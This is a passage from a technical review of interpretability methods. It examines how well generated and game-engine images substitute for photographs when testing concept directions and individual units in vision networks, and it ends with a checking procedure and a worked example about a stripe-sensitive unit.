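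The low cosines don't necessarily mean that the generators drew the concepts badly. Astolfi and colleagues used the same control images for both directions. If the controls were photographs, the generated direction includes the difference between generated images and photographs as well as the concept. Suppose the generated style shifts the average activations 1.4 times as far as the concept does, in an unrelated direction. The cosine is then

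1 / √(1 + 1.4²) = 0.58,

even if every image shows the concept perfectly. Using generated controls for the generated direction would remove most of this shift. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because a large shift common to all images from one generator would make it hard for any concept to reach 0.89.

Shared controls can also make the cosine too high. If the controls are unusual, both directions point away from them, and even unrelated concepts look similar. Comparing the generated direction for "striped" with the photographic directions for "cracked" and "woven" would give a baseline.

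#### The comparison in CLIP

Astolfi and colleagues also compared the images in CLIP's embedding space, where the results look much better. The average similarity was 0.74 between photographs of the same concept and 0.67 to 0.71 between photographs and generated images. These numbers are on a different scale from those for the concept directions, so 0.74 isn't an upper limit for the 0.54 to 0.59 above.

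The small gap is also misleading. The generated images were very similar to one another, at 0.86 to 0.91, and a tight cluster of typical pictures should resemble the photographs more than the photographs resemble each other. If the figures are averages over pairs of images, with embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between the average photograph and the average Stable Diffusion image is

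0.743 + 0.876 − 2 × 0.708 = 0.20.

This would be 0 if the two averages were the same. The photographs' average squared distance from their centre is 1 − 0.743 = 0.26, so the shift from photographs to generated images is nearly as large as the ordinary variation among photographs of one concept.

#### Diversity

For each concept, the team drew two separate, equally sized subsets of images, computed a direction from each, and measured consistency as the cosine between the two directions. Generated images gave more consistent directions than photographs at every subset size. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that the generators fail to capture how varied the concepts are.

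This is probably right, but consistent directions can have another cause. For subsets of u images, the expected cosine is roughly

D² / (D² + σ²/u),

where D is the distance between the average concept image and the average control, and σ² is the total variance of the concept images. With D² = 1, σ² = 10 and u = 50, it is 0.83. Halving the variance raises it to 0.91, but so does doubling D², which a distinctive generated style could do without making the images any less varied. Reporting D and σ² separately would tell the two apart.

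#### Influence on a class

The team paired each concept with a related ImageNet class and used Visual-TCAV to estimate the concept's influence on that class. The scores from generated images differed from those from photographs by about 0.04 on average. This difference is large relative to many of the photographic scores, which were below 0.1.

| Class: concept | Photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
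|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard: leopard print | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| Leopard: feline | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Leopard: rodent | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Stone wall: stone | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| Stone wall: cracked | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Stone wall: lichen | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Dalmatian: spotted | 0.171 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

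For leopards and stone walls, the generated images gave almost the same order of concepts as the photographs, but lower scores. Any of the generators would have been enough to find which concepts matter most for "leopard", but someone using the generated images might have wrongly concluded that spots hardly matter for "Dalmatian".

Astolfi and colleagues stress a test showing that the scores from photographs and generated images have different distributions (p < 10⁻⁶). With so many scores, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and the test doesn't measure whether the concepts rank in the same order in both sets.

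With the original TCAV score, replacing photographs with generated images sometimes reversed the conclusion. For "woven" and the class "overskirt", the score was 0.05 with photographs and with Stable Diffusion, but 0.63 with Flux and 0.61 with GPT-Image-1. Different sets of photographs can also give different scores. For "Dalmatian", the score was 0.17 with photographs labelled "dotted" and 0.94 with photographs labelled "spotted". The dotted images came from a collection of textures and the spotted ones from an online search, so they may well have shown different patterns. An experimenter should therefore check what a set of photographs shows before treating it as the standard.

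#### Removing the concept

Finally, GPT-Image-1 edited each concept out of photographs of its related class. The concept's influence score fell by 0.031 on average when the direction came from photographs, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 when it came from generated images. This adds little to the previous test, because the scores for directions from generated images were mostly lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

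To check the edits, the team compared the drop in each photographic score with the drop in the classifier's confidence and found a rank correlation of 0.66. Some of this correlation is expected, because removing the pattern from a picture of a honeycomb also removes the object itself. A sham edit, which redraws each picture without removing anything, would show how much of the lost confidence came from the redrawing.

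### Tuning the generator with a few photographs

Fine-tuning an image generator on a few photographs of a concept can bring the generated images closer to the real ones. Campi and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the cosine between generated and photographic directions for 34 concepts.

| Concept | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 |
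| Crystalline | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Cast iron | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Steeple | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 34 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The cosine rose for 27 concepts after tuning, fell for five and stayed the same for two. Most of the large gains were for concepts that had started badly, so tuning seems worth trying when the first images look wrong, but not routinely. Switching to a larger generator, SDXL, without tuning left the average cosine at 0.69.

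Campi and colleagues conclude that generated images work particularly well for simple concepts such as textures. The results for individual concepts support this only weakly. Before tuning, "cloister" and "kitchen" both scored 0.89, higher than any texture.

Tuning also makes the photographs less useful as a check. If the tuning photographs all show pens on white desks, the generator may learn to draw white desks, and its images will then agree better with other photographs from that collection. The photographs for the final comparison should come from a different source.

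### Newer generators and worse training data

A recent result suggests that this problem does not fade as generators improve. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets of 100,000 images, covering 200 ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them on photographs. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though those generators followed prompts better.

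To find out why, they removed different kinds of information from the images. Classifiers trained on depth maps, which contain shapes but no textures, came closer to the accuracy achieved with real training images. Classifiers limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which therefore relied on texture, did much worse than their counterparts trained on photographs. Fine detail was also less realistic than coarse detail.

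The other cause was low diversity. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby in CLIP's embedding space. Images from many newer models clustered tightly in a small part of the space that the photographs occupied. The main object in these generated images was usually centred and clear, often against a plain or blurred background. Prompts based on detailed captions of real photographs increased coverage but hardly improved textures.

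The images can still be useful for testing, because a test image only has to show a zebra, while a training set has to cover the full range of what zebras look like. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated images well, which suggests that the objects in them were clear enough.

Units that respond to fine texture probably need checking with photographs more than units that respond to shapes. A test set of easy, centred objects can also make a unit look more reliable than it is, because the set contains few distant, blurred or partly hidden examples. Varied and detailed prompts help, and an experimenter can calculate the test set's coverage to see which photographs have no generated counterpart.

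### What gives generated images away

Vision networks usually respond differently to photographs and generated images. Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini (2026), in *Exploring real–synthetic boundaries in diffusion latent space*, trained linear classifiers to separate the two using features from existing networks. The classifiers were about 93% accurate with ResNet-50's features, 95% with DINO's and 98% with CLIP's. But the photographs and generated images came from different collections, so differences in framing or image format may have made the task easier.

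Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, controlled for content by describing each photograph in a set in words and generating new images from the descriptions. A linear classifier on CLIP's features reached an average precision of 0.92, where guessing would give about 0.5.

They then used CLIP to score every image on 168 photographic properties. Compared with the original photographs, generated images had tidier framing, cleaner low-light areas and more of the background streaks typical of panning shots, and they looked less like documentary pictures or instant film. A classifier given only these 168 scores did fairly well, but not as well as one given all of CLIP's features, so the list is incomplete. Willi and colleagues also warn that the correlations don't show which properties the detector relies on.

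An experimenter can still use the list to choose controls. If a unit responds more to generated images of mugs than to photographs of them, tidy framing may be one cause, and the experimenter can test this by cropping the photographs more neatly.

A classifier can separate photographs from generated images even if a particular unit doesn't respond to the difference. Let s be the average shift in a layer's activations from photographs to generated images, and let a unit's activation be the weighted sum w · a of that layer's activations a. The unit's average activation then shifts by w · s, which can be zero even when s is large enough for a classifier to detect easily.

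Detectors also transfer poorly between generators. When Bonechi and colleagues trained linear detectors on Stable Diffusion features of images from one generator and tested them on images from another, accuracy fell from at least 98% to between 53% and 66%. Willi and colleagues' CLIP detector, trained on images from diffusion models, scored 0.42, below chance, on a test made up mostly of GAN images.

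Images from one generator therefore seem to lack many of the traces that another leaves, though the two may share some. A detector that compared each image with its nearest neighbours still scored 77% to 88% on unfamiliar generators.

### Comparing renders with photographs

Rendered images are easier to check in one respect, because an experimenter can recreate a real scene object by object. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) asked eight vision-language models to count chess pieces in 80 real images, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, and in matching renders. For at least six of the models, the correlation between answers for real and rendered scenes was above 0.9.

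This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Arnould and colleagues averaged the answers for each number of pieces before calculating the correlation, which left eight points per model. Any model that gives higher answers when there are more pieces will have a high correlation. Suppose a model counts the real pieces perfectly, but answers n/2 + 1 for n rendered pieces. Its correlation is exactly 1, even though it counts eight rendered pieces as five.

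The matching scenes allow a better test, which is to subtract the network's output for each render from its output for the paired real image, then report the average difference and its spread. The same test works for a single unit, using its activations instead of the network's output. Chess pieces are simple, rigid objects, so good agreement on them would be weak evidence of agreement on fur or skin.

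#### Making renders look more like photographs

Researchers can also try to make rendered images look more like photographs. In *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap in Game Engine Synthetic Datasets*, Pasios (2026) processed game-engine images in two steps. The diffusion model FLUX.2 first redrew each image with more realistic materials and lighting. REGEN, a network trained to make simulated driving scenes resemble real ones, then adjusted the result to look more like a chosen set of photographs.

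Pasios measured the remaining gap with CMMD, which compares two sets of images in CLIP's embedding space. CMMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The calculation for the Milan study did the same, but CMMD uses a more flexible measure of similarity. The table shows the distance to KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car.

| Version | Virtual KITTI 2 | Grand Theft Auto V |
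|---|---|---|
| Original render | 3.73 | 6.32 |
| FLUX.2 only | 2.49 | 5.67 |
| REGEN only | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| FLUX.2, then REGEN | 1.78 | 3.96 |

Virtual KITTI 2 gives the clearer result because it recreates scenes from the real KITTI photographs, so most of the remaining distance should come from appearance. The Grand Theft Auto images show traffic from the air, and changing their style can't make them match views from a car. Measuring the distance between two halves of the real KITTI set would show how much of the 1.78 exceeds the ordinary difference between sets of real photographs.

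Pasios ran existing segmentation and detection networks on the processed images to check that the objects had stayed in place. The networks' scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. This check would catch a missing car, but perhaps not a change in a car's paint or reflections.

Rendering is useful for testing a unit partly because the experimenter knows every property of the image, which is no longer true after this processing. The prompt for FLUX.2 included film grain and cinematic lighting, which could affect a unit by themselves. It is safer to run the test on both the original and the processed renders. If viewpoint has the same effect in both, the artificial look of the originals is unlikely to explain it.

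### A procedure for checking a result

The following procedure combines these checks for a single unit:

1. Decide in advance what would count as agreement. For example, the effect of the concept in photographs should have the same sign as in synthetic images and be at least half as large.
2. Repeat part of the experiment with photographs. They should cover the same combinations of factors where possible, and people should check what they show without seeing the activations. For small objects, the experimenter can take the photographs, with and without the concept.
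3. Repeat the same part with a second, unlike source of synthetic images, such as a game engine after a diffusion model.
4. Run every set through a unit with a known answer, such as the "zebra" output in a test of stripes.
5. Compare the effect of the concept across sources, look at the images behind any disagreement, and report the disagreement along with the main result.

Two versions of the same generator are too similar to count as different sources. Bonechi and colleagues trained classifiers that could easily pick out images from DALL-E 3 but had great trouble telling Stable Diffusion 1.4 from version 1.5. The switch from SDXL to FLUX.1 in LINE was more useful than a change of version.

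If even the "zebra" output, the unit with a known answer, doesn't respond more to the zebra photographs than to the horse photographs, something is probably wrong with the photographs or their labels. In that case, results from these photographs aren't evidence against the hypothesis.

#### A worked example

Suppose tests with generated animals and fabrics suggest that a unit responds to stripes. The experimenter then repeats the animal tests with, say, 40 images of zebras and 40 of plain horses from each source.

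| Source | Zebras | Horses | Effect on the unit | Effect on the "zebra" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 12 |
| Game engine | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Photographs | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11 |

The effect in photographs (3.0) has the right sign and just passes the threshold of half the effect in generated images (5.7). But the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. The "zebra" output responds about equally to all three sources, so the photographs seem to show zebras clearly enough.

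The experimenter therefore looks at the individual pictures. In 20 of the 40 photographs, the zebra is far away and its stripes are thin. The unit's average activation is 8 for the nearby zebras and 2 for the distant ones, no higher than for plain horses. The diffusion model drew 38 nearby zebras and only two distant ones, with the same two averages:

diffusion model: (38 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 40 = 7.7,

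photographs: (20 × 8 + 20 × 2) / 40 = 5.0.

So the unit responds the same way to nearby zebras in generated images and photographs, and the results differ because the two sources don't show distant zebras equally often. A more realistic generator wouldn't have helped if it also produced mostly close-ups.

This explanation came from looking at the data, so it needs a separate test. In the game engine, the experimenter can move the camera back from the same zebra in steps, and then widen the stripes on the distant zebra. If the activation falls with distance and recovers when the stripes are widened, the width of the stripes in the image is the likely cause. The report should then describe the unit as responding to broad stripes, and give the effect for near and distant zebras separately instead of the average of 5.7.
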